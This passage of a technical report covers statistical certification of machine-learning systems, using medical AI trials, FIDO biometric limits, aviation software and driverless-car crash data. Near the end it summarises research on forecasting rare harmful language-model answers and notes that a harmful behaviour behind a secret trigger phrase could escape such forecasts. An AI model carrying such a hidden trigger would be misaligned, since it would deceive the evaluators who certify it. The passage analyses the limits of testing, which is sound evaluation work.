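A provider can also create the problem by submitting ten versions of a model and certifying the best. The usual advice is to choose one version beforehand and test only that. Westphal and colleagues argue against this because the provider may choose badly and cannot correct the choice afterwards. They would test several promising versions on the same cases, with a correction that is milder when the versions give similar answers. In their simulations, this led on average to a better final model and a higher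 chance of success. It is a sensible option for a certifier if the test plan names all the versions.

### Results for subgroups

Suppose hiring software agrees with the recruiters on 940 of 1,000 applications, including 47 of the 50 from people over 60. The agreement rate is 94% in both cases, but the 95% confidence interval is 92.3% to 95.4% for all applicants and 83.5% to 98.7% for those over 60. To show at the 5% significance level that its agreement rate for the older group is above 90%, the software would have to agree with the recruiters on at least 49 of the 50 applications. If its true rate were 94%, it would do so only 19% of the time.

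The simple interval formula is also unreliable in groups this small. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, Maguire and colleagues, 2020) recommends other methods when *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) is below 5. Here the product is 50 × 0.94 × 0.06, or about 2.8.

| Method | 95% interval for 47 of 50 | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 87.4% to 100.6% | Can go above 100% |
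| Wilson | 83.8% to 97.9% | Contains the true value close to 95% of the time |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.5% to 98.7% | Contains the true value at least 95% of the time |

The simple formula puts the lower end almost four percentage points too high, which favours the provider. Clopper–Pearson is safer for a certificate because its intervals tend to be too wide rather than too narrow.

A test can also miss a real difference when one group is small. Suppose the software is right on 450 of 500 men's applications (90%) and 42 of 50 women's (84%). A standard test finds no significant difference, but the interval for women runs from 71% to 93%. A certificate stating only that the testers "found no significant difference between men and women" would be correct but of little use to a deployer, who can't see how bad the performance for women could be without the interval.

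Wiesbrock would keep dividing the cases into groups until the system is about equally likely to fail on every case within a group, but admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. In the melanoma example, testing all 120 combinations of sex, skin type, age and diagnosis with 300 cases each would take 36,000 cases. Even then, a detector with an 80% chance of passing in each combination would almost certainly fail the test in at least one.

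A workable compromise is to choose a few groups before the test, draw enough cases from each, and require the system to pass in all of them. The report can still give results for other groups, with their intervals, as long as it does not present them as proof. The FDA has a similar rule for drug labels, which may include descriptive results but must not imply more certainty than the trial supports. Choosing the groups in advance also protects the provider, because someone who looks through 20 small groups will probably find one or two with poor scores even if the software works equally well for everyone.

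### Cases that are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that each case provides new information. Four photographs of the same patient's skin provide less than four times as much information as one, because a detector that misclassifies one will often misclassify the others. Statisticians call such a group of related cases a cluster. Applications for the same vacancy, parts from the same batch, and language model test questions about the same text can also form clusters.

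The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. With *m* cases per cluster, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

For 1,000 images, four from each of 250 patients, and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. The images therefore provide only as much information as 400 independent ones. Suppose the detector is right on 920 of the 1,000 and the requirement is 90%. If the testers treat the images as independent, the p-value is about 0.02 and the detector passes. If they use the effective sample size of 400, it is about 0.09 and the detector fails. Ignoring the clustering raises the risk of a false pass from the intended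 5% to about 15%.

More images of the same patients would hardly help. With 40 images per patient, the testers would have 10,000 images, but these would provide only as much information as about 490 independent ones. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, describe the extreme case, in which all members of a cluster are identical, so measuring more than one adds nothing.

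Nobody knows ρ before the test. Littenberg and MacLean calculated it for 112 characteristics of diabetes patients, using medical practices as the clusters. The values ranged from 0 to 0.288, with a median of 0.0185. Even a small correlation matters in large clusters. *Taking a closer look*, a trial of a diagnostic app in urgent care, assumed a correlation of 0.01 and 36 patients per cluster. This gave a design effect of 1.35, so the trial needed 35% more patients.

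After the test, the testers can measure the effect directly, for example with the cluster bootstrap. A computer draws patients at random from the test set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the images of each patient it draws. It calculates the accuracy, repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

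Ying and colleagues tried this on 200 eyes from 100 premature infants. Readers had checked photographs of the eyes for a serious eye disease, with a sensitivity of 83.7%. The confidence interval was 22.4 percentage points wide when the eyes were treated as independent and 23.9 points with the cluster bootstrap. The difference is small partly because each infant has only two eyes, so the design effect cannot be more than 2. It is also small because the narrower interval was calculated with the cautious Clopper–Pearson method. The simple formula would have given an interval 20.7 points wide.

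Many studies of medical AI still ignore the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a systematic review, found that many reports had counted several teeth or images from one person as independent. Sometimes nobody can correct the mistake later. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* used data that did not link images to patients, so the number of images from each patient was unknown. Testers should therefore record which patient, batch or vacancy each case belongs to when they collect it.

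### What the test report should print

Papers often omit even basic information about uncertainty. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining structures such as tumours in medical images) from a leading 2023 conference. More than half did not assess how much performance varied, and only one gave a confidence interval. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) also covers classification papers from that conference. Of those that reported any uncertainty, only 12% gave confidence intervals.

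A report on the 250 patients could give everything a reader needs to check the result in a few lines. If the detector had been right on 940 of the 1,000 images, the entries might be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Counts | 940 of 1,000 images right (94.0%), from 250 patients |
| Interval | 91.7% to 96.3% |
| Method | Simple formula, using 400 independent cases to allow for four images per patient (ρ = 0.5) |
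| Confidence level | 95%, two-sided |
| Requirement and decision | Above 90%; passed a one-sided test at 5% on the first attempt |
| Exclusions | 50 blurred images, which the testers removed before scoring |

Excluding images can change the certification decision. If the detector would have been wrong on all 50 blurred images, its score on the full set would be 940 out of 1,050, or 89.5%, which is below the requirement. The testers should leave those images out only if the operating domain excludes blurred photographs and the deployer has a way to reject them.

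## What figures do medical and biometric approvals already demand?

Some machine-learning systems already have to meet performance thresholds set before testing. The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, has used such thresholds to judge software that diagnoses eye disease. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes standards for passwordless login, uses them for fingerprint and face recognition.

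### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness. IDx-DR examines photographs of both eyes and reports whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, without a doctor checking the images. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine, based partly on a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

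A 2017 study at ten primary care practices included 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographer's pictures by majority vote, without seeing the software's results, and their grades were the reference standard. The researchers counted one result per patient, based on the worse eye, to avoid treating two eyes from the same person as independent cases.

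IDx, the software's developer, paid for the trial and designed it with input from the FDA. A contractor held the locked software and the results, and gave IDx no access to either until the data were final.

| Measure | Correct answers | Estimate | 95% interval | Null hypothesis | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

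The estimates differ slightly from the raw shares (87.4% and 89.5%) because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the deliberate recruitment of some higher-risk patients.

The lower end of the sensitivity interval, 81.8%, is below the 85% target. Abràmoff and colleagues call 85% a "superiority endpoint" and report that the system exceeded it, but only the estimate was above 85%. The formal test was whether sensitivity was above 75%, with a 2.5% risk of a false pass, and the system passed easily. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would do at least as well as IDx-DR, finding 173 or more of the 198 patients, about 20% of the time. IDx-DR would have had to find 179 to show a sensitivity above 85% at the same significance level.

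The FDA's decision summary, reprinted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* entry, gives only 85% and 82.5% as the performance thresholds. Someone who reads only that summary could easily conclude that the trial had proved a sensitivity above 85%. The distinction makes no difference for specificity, since the whole interval lies above both numbers.

### The patients left out

Of the 892 patients who completed all procedures, the main analysis covers 819. By the paper's count, 40 of the others had no complete reference grade, and the software rejected the images of 33 as too poor. (The FDA's summary gives the same numbers in one paragraph and 35 and 38 in others.)

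Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results assuming the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. That is still above 75%, but the whole interval is now below 85%.

Ten of the 33 patients with rejected images had the disease. The software's sensitivity is 83% (173 of 208 patients with the disease) if those ten count as missed, and 88% if they count as found because the clinic sends everyone without a result to a specialist. Under the product's warnings, clinics should retest or refer such patients, so the sensitivity a clinic achieves depends partly on whether its staff do so.

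The excluded patients were also more likely to be Black (47%, compared with 28% of those analysed). The paper reports no significant difference in race between the two groups, but a standard test of these percentages gives a p-value of about 0.001. The accuracy figures therefore describe Black patients less completely than white patients.

### What the authorisation established

The trial supports a claim only about adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The evidence is good within those limits, especially for the worst cases. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was at risk, although with so few patients the confidence interval for that rate is 86.2% to 99.9%. In a separate study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each with two cameras, and the software gave the same answer every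 time for 23 of them.

The trial did not measure whether screening saves anyone's sight. It also gave little information about other eye diseases, and the FDA's summary includes a warning that the software does not screen for glaucoma.

Whether 87% is good enough depends on how well eye doctors do. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors examining patients directly averaged sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Those studies involved other patients, so they cannot show that the software is better, but they suggest that the 85% target is demanding. An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset. The researchers attribute the lower score in the clinics to novice photographers, a stricter reference standard and a less selective choice of patients. A certificate based on the laboratory figure would have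 implied that the software misses 3% of cases, but it missed about 13% in the clinics.

The software's precision was 73% (173 of its 238 alarms were correct), but this figure was higher because the trial recruited extra high-risk patients. Of the 500 analysed patients recruited without that targeting, 97 (19%) had the disease. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of only 48%.

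### What the label must state

With the authorisation, the FDA created a class for retinal diagnostic software and set binding rules for every later product in it. Manufacturers must test sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values (the shares of positive and negative results that are correct) under the expected conditions of use. They must give a confidence interval for each, and they may not treat several images of one patient as independent without justification. They must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera.

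The label must include a summary of clinical performance for each output, with confidence intervals, and a description of the patients and clinics in the trial. It must also include warnings about image quality and unapproved uses. Buyers of this software therefore get most of the information that the AI Act's rule on declared accuracy does not require.

The class rules contain no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so each manufacturer sets targets in its own trial plan. These targets are not strict pass marks, because a device can miss one and still be cleared. Innolitics summarises the clearance of a later device whose specificity with two images per eye fell slightly below its preset goal. The manufacturer argued that this posed no risk because sensitivity was high and the device would not miss patients with the disease, which is a reasonable medical argument.

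### Evidence since 2018

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the system as LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a later randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Uptake matters because a moderately accurate test that everyone takes can find more disease than an excellent one that half of patients skip. The same paper cites a study of 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme, in which a rival system, EyeArt, found 95.7% of cases that needed referral.

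Measuring sensitivity in ordinary clinics is harder, because most patients with a negative result do not see a specialist who would notice a missed case. A programme could send a random sample of them for a full examination, but would have to pay for those examinations.

Manufacturers have also run new trials for new equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a company-funded 2023 study, at eight practices, of a version with a handheld camera that takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of another rival, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. For a 2022 software update to IDx-DR, however, the company re-used the 2017 data. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* entry gives a sensitivity of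 87.7%, with an interval of 82.2% to 92.0%. Re-using data is much cheaper than running a new trial, but the interval does not account for anything the developers may have learned from those patients since the first trial.

### The FIDO limits for biometrics

Fingerprint and face recognition can make three kinds of error that matter here. A false acceptance lets in a stranger, and a false rejection keeps out the owner. A spoof acceptance lets in someone who presents a copy of the owner, such as a printed photograph or a gelatin fingerprint. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) limits all three for components built into phones and other login devices:

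| Level | Test subjects | False acceptance | False rejection | Spoof acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

This is version 4.1, which FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists as active. One passage in it contradicts the table by applying the 0.01% limit to levels 2 and 2+ instead of 1+ and 2+. The table must be right, because 25 people are too few to demonstrate such a low rate. The table also fits the certificate described in Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*. Elan's fingerprint reader had no false acceptances against a limit of 1%, and 3.6% false rejections against a limit of 7%.

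Each test subject enrols and then tries to log in ten times, which gives the false rejection rate. The laboratory stores these attempts and compares them with the other subjects' enrolments to get the false acceptance rate. For fingerprints, up to four fingers of one person count as separate subjects, so a test with 245 subjects may involve only 123 people.

The system passes if, for both rates, the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval is below the limit. A system exactly at a limit would therefore pass that part about 20% of the time, compared with 2.5% under the formal test for IDx-DR. FIDO justifies the 80% level by saying that providers aim well below the limits to avoid failing by chance. In its simulation of the 0.01% limit, the 80% rule allowed 23 false acceptances in 298,900 comparisons, and a 95% rule would have allowed 17.

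The laboratory calculates the interval with a form of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples people first and then each person's attempts. The result can therefore depend on how the rejections are spread across people. With 25 people and ten attempts each, a false rejection rate of 3.6% means 9 rejections. If nine different people had one each, the upper end of the interval would be about 5%, well within the 7% limit. If one person had all nine, it would be about 7%, close to failing, because some owners might hardly be able to use the device.

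When a test finds no errors, every bootstrap resample also has none, so FIDO uses a formula instead. For 25 people, it divides 1.61 by the 300 possible pairs, which gives an upper limit of 0.54% on the error rate. The formula treats the pairs as independent, but each person appears in 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Spoofs and stated limits

To test resistance to spoofing, the laboratory copies 15 people's faces or fingers using 14 methods and tries each copy ten times, for 150 attempts per method. At levels 2 and 2+, the system may accept at most 10 of the 150 attempts for any method.

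Here FIDO uses the raw count, with no allowance for chance. Even if the attempts were independent, the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval for 10 out of 150 would be about 9%, above the 7% limit. Under the rule FIDO uses for the other two errors, the system could accept only 7 of the 150. A system that is weak against a single method, one that truly succeeds 7% of the time, would pass on that method about half the time. However, having to pass on all 14 methods makes the test harder for a system that is mediocre against all of them.

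The 14 methods include paper masks and videos from cheap deepfake tools, but not silicone masks or other attacks that need experts. The false acceptance rate covers only strangers who use their own face or finger, and the document warns that this rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. A phone's owner might mistake "0.01% false acceptance" for the chance that a thief gets in.

Testing performance for different groups is optional. Providers can have the laboratory check that false rejections stay below 6% for each of three age groups, two genders and three ranges of skin tone. FIDO chose 6% to keep the chance of wrongly concluding that a group fares worse below 5%. The document doesn't give the chance of missing a group that really does fare worse, which is the mistake that would hurt users.

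### Who tests, and who decides

| | IDx-DR | FIDO components |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the data | Clinics and contractors in a trial the company paid for | A laboratory accredited by FIDO |
| Who sets the threshold | The company, with FDA input, for one trial | FIDO, for all products at a level |
| Pass rule | Confidence bound against 75% and 77.5%; estimate against 85% and 82.5% | 80% confidence bound for false acceptance and rejection; raw count for spoofs |
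| What becomes public | Results with intervals | The certified level; the provider decides whether to release the report |

FIDO's laboratories have more independence. They recruit the test subjects and run the tests, and FIDO's secretariat approves the test plan. The provider chooses how strict the matching is but must fix this setting before testing. For software-only products, the laboratory has sole access to the system during the test and may not pass the subjects' images to the provider.

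At levels 1 and 2, however, the 0.01% false acceptance rate comes from the provider's own data, and the laboratory checks that its own average result is no worse. With 25 people it has about 6,000 comparisons, so a single false acceptance would put its result above the claimed 1 in 10,000. But if the true rate were 1 in 5,000, twice the claimed rate, the laboratory would still see no false acceptances about 30% of the time.

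FIDO's fixed limits make products easy to compare, while the FDA's approach allows targets to vary with the illness and the available alternatives. An AI certifier could combine FIDO's independent testing with the published confidence intervals that the FDA requires, and require the confidence bound to meet its published requirement.

### Why these tasks suit numerical limits

These medical and biometric systems each do one narrow job with a yes-or-no answer, so testers can count errors. Testers can also establish the right answer without asking the provider. A FIDO laboratory knows whose finger is on the sensor. For the eye disease, specialists already had a common grading scale and an experienced reading centre.

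Even a medical reference standard depends on the instrument used to set it. In the IDx-DR trial, scans of retinal thickness showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, only 6 of whom the expert readers had identified from photographs. Adding the scan results to the reference standard lowered the software's measured sensitivity from 87.2% to 85.9%. For hiring software, where recruiters may disagree about what makes a good candidate, the choice of reference could change the result far more.

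The effort needed to find errors also differs. The IDx-DR trial had to enrol 900 people to analyse 198 with the disease. A biometric laboratory can pair every subject with every other, so 245 subjects give 29,890 pairs, enough to test a limit of 1 in 10,000. Testers of most other systems, including those in aircraft, cannot multiply their test cases this way.

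## Can testing show that failures are extremely rare?

Some requirements allow so few failures that testers should expect to see none. Even if a test produces no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of all cases, and testers draw *n* cases independently. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

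(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*. The upper bound is therefore about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
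| 1 per billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years for one copy |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. A test plan that allows one failure therefore needs about 4,700 cases to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

A system must be much better than the requirement to be likely to pass a test that allows no failures. A system that fails on average once in 3,000 cases is three times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would have to be about 13 times better than the limit.

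The cases must also come from the operating domain, and they can easily omit rare dangers. If a child runs into the road on 1 in 10,000 drives, a random sample of 3,000 drives has a 74% chance of containing no such event.

### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a reason for such a strict target. If a system only just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the overall risk is higher because each aircraft has many critical systems.

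Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait is about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

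Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 without one. To give it even odds of running a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce new faults. Retraining a neural network can change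 its answers to cases it used to get right, so the testers would have to start counting again.

Butler and Finelli find an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs per second, so the exception does not apply to them. It could apply to an emergency shutdown system if testers can generate realistic emergencies and check each answer automatically.

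Very reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this from many switches in use, not from a test beforehand.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths,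 so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. NBC Bay Area reported on a fatal pile-up in San Francisco in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. According to the company's account, quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was waiting for a pedestrian in September 2025, and another vehicle then hit the rider and fled.

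The software does not appear to have caused either crash, but the upper bound on the failure rate depends on whether a certifier counts them as failures. If the certifier counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo, and these were the only two, the bound is 6.3 divided by 271.3 million miles, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. If the certifier counts only deaths that the software caused, and finds none, the bound is 1.1 per 100 million miles.

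Comparing the second figure with the national rate of 1.09 for human drivers would be unfair, even though they look similar, because the national rate includes every road death, whoever was to blame. The national rate is also a slightly off benchmark for the first figure, because it counts the deaths in a two-car crash once and divides them by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a fleet's record counts every crash that involves one of its cars. A certifier therefore has to define both a failure and the human benchmark before looking at the data.

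Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. If the benchmark of 58 is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's crash count may be slightly too low because it leaves out cases for which the company has not yet obtained a police report.

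*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The cars' crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' for crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. They could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

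The evidence now clearly favours Waymo over human drivers for crashes and injuries on city streets, but the question remains open for deaths. The Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) could still treat the whole question as open in January 2026, before the IIHS study came out.

Three details limit what a certificate could take from these figures:

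- **Software versions.** Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases, so the current release has far fewer miles behind it than the total suggests.
- **Roads.** The comparison covers surface streets only, because Waymo has few freeway miles so far.
- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opens, which don't depend on passengers, have fallen by 82% as well.

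### How aviation certifies software without a failure rate

Aviation regulators apply the one-in-a-billion target to an event that threatens the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls. They do not ask for 3 billion hours of testing to show that the target is met. Engineers work out which combinations of broken parts would cause the event, then calculate its probability from the known failure rates of those parts. The calculation includes no failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the target with the words "excluding software faults".

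For software, regulators rely on evidence about how developers wrote and checked it. Under the main standard, DO-178C, developers must provide more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. They must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the strictest level, they must also show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome on its own. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes such a standard, which offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed".

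This approach avoids an unsupported number, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is low. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a British aviation official, who admitted that his authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, although it had certified the aircraft. A good record for the development method helps only a little. If all ten systems produced by a method were sufficiently reliable, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) that the next one will not be.

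Neural networks make process evidence harder to obtain. Nobody can link the requirement "recognise a runway" to particular numbers in a network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add that individual neurons don't have clear meanings as program variables do, so counting how many neurons a test activates may reveal little about safety.

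The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on this gap. Its 2024 concept paper gives guidance for machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first detailed proposal for AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which is not binding until EASA adopts a final text. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE also set up a joint committee to write a development standard for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983/ED-324). Both efforts focus on evidence about data, training and testing, so they extend aviation's existing approach rather than replace it with a measured failure rate.

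### Backup systems that fail together

A designer can add a second system that takes over when the first one fails. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million demands (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). Testers could check each system with 30,000 demands instead of checking the pair with 300 million.

The result depends almost entirely on the two systems failing independently. If 1% of the first system's failures also affect the second, both fail about once in a million demands, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

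Shared failures can occur even when two teams work separately, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of camera images show a pedestrian in fog, and each of two networks misses 1% of those pedestrians and none of the others. Each network then fails once in 10,000 images. But whenever one fails, the image is foggy, so the other has a 1% chance of failing too. Both miss the pedestrian once in a million images, although neither network influences the other. Networks trained on the same data would probably do worse.

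Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million inputs and found that they failed simultaneously far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more reliable.

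Testing the pair for shared failures raises the original problem again. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed the versions failed independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

A more promising design pairs a neural network with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults at all, such as a short program that brakes when radar detects an obstacle. Suppose the network fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup is perfect for those demands. The chance that both fail is then at most 1 in a million (1/10,000 × 1%), however often an imperfect backup would fail. Engineers still have to justify the 99%, which they could do with a mathematical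 proof of the program. The radar can also fail, so its hardware failure rate must be estimated separately. The argument would not work for two neural networks, because a perfect network is unlikely for any real application, according to Bensalem and colleagues.

### Evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule ignores all evidence except the test. In an email quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini says Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

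Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence, such as simulations or experience with similar systems. An assessor normally has to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which can lead to guesswork. With conservative Bayesian methods, the assessor has to state much less, perhaps only how confident they are that the rate is below some value. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits this statement.

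Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly a tenth and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are

(0.9 / 0.1) × *e*^((*h* − *h*/10) × *n*)

where *h* is the human rate per mile. A 95% probability corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

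| Confidence before the test | Death-free miles needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

The weakness of the method, shown in the last row, is that an assessor who is confident enough at the start does not need a test. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem for software that must run for a million hours. If testers can run it for only 1,000 hours, the assessor has to believe almost from the start that it will run for a million. Prior evidence can usefully reduce the testing needed, perhaps by a factor of three or four here, but a certificate should therefore state the assessor's starting confidence and the reasons for it.

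### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Testers can also extrapolate from milder or more frequent events. For example, they could use Waymo's serious injury crashes to estimate deaths. If driverless cars had the same ratio of deaths to serious injuries as human drivers, 95% fewer serious injury crashes would imply roughly 95% fewer deaths. But a car that rarely makes small mistakes could still make an unusual one at high speed, and then the ratio would differ. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only software makes.

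Researchers at Anthropic applied extrapolation to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A test of 10,000 queries with no harmful answer gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful answers, which still allows 300,000 in a billion queries. The researchers therefore estimated, for each query, the probability that the model would answer harmfully, even when that probability was too small to show up in a few attempts. They found that the highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of queries grew.

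In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 queries might have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, the riskiest of 1,000 a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 a 1 in 10,000 chance. Ordinary testing would probably find nothing. But if the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10 million queries has a 1 in 10 chance of a harmful answer, so the developer has a warning before releasing the model.

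The researchers' forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. That is a large improvement on the zero-failure rule, but the forecasts rely on an observed pattern that may not always hold. They would miss a harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase, because queries without the phrase might give no hint of it. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers, which is unlikely once some users try to provoke harmful answers.

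### Is a tiny number worth stating?

Ladkin (2005) recommends dropping claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. A figure such as "one failure per billion hours" looks like a measurement, and a reader may trust it more than an admission that the rate is unknown.

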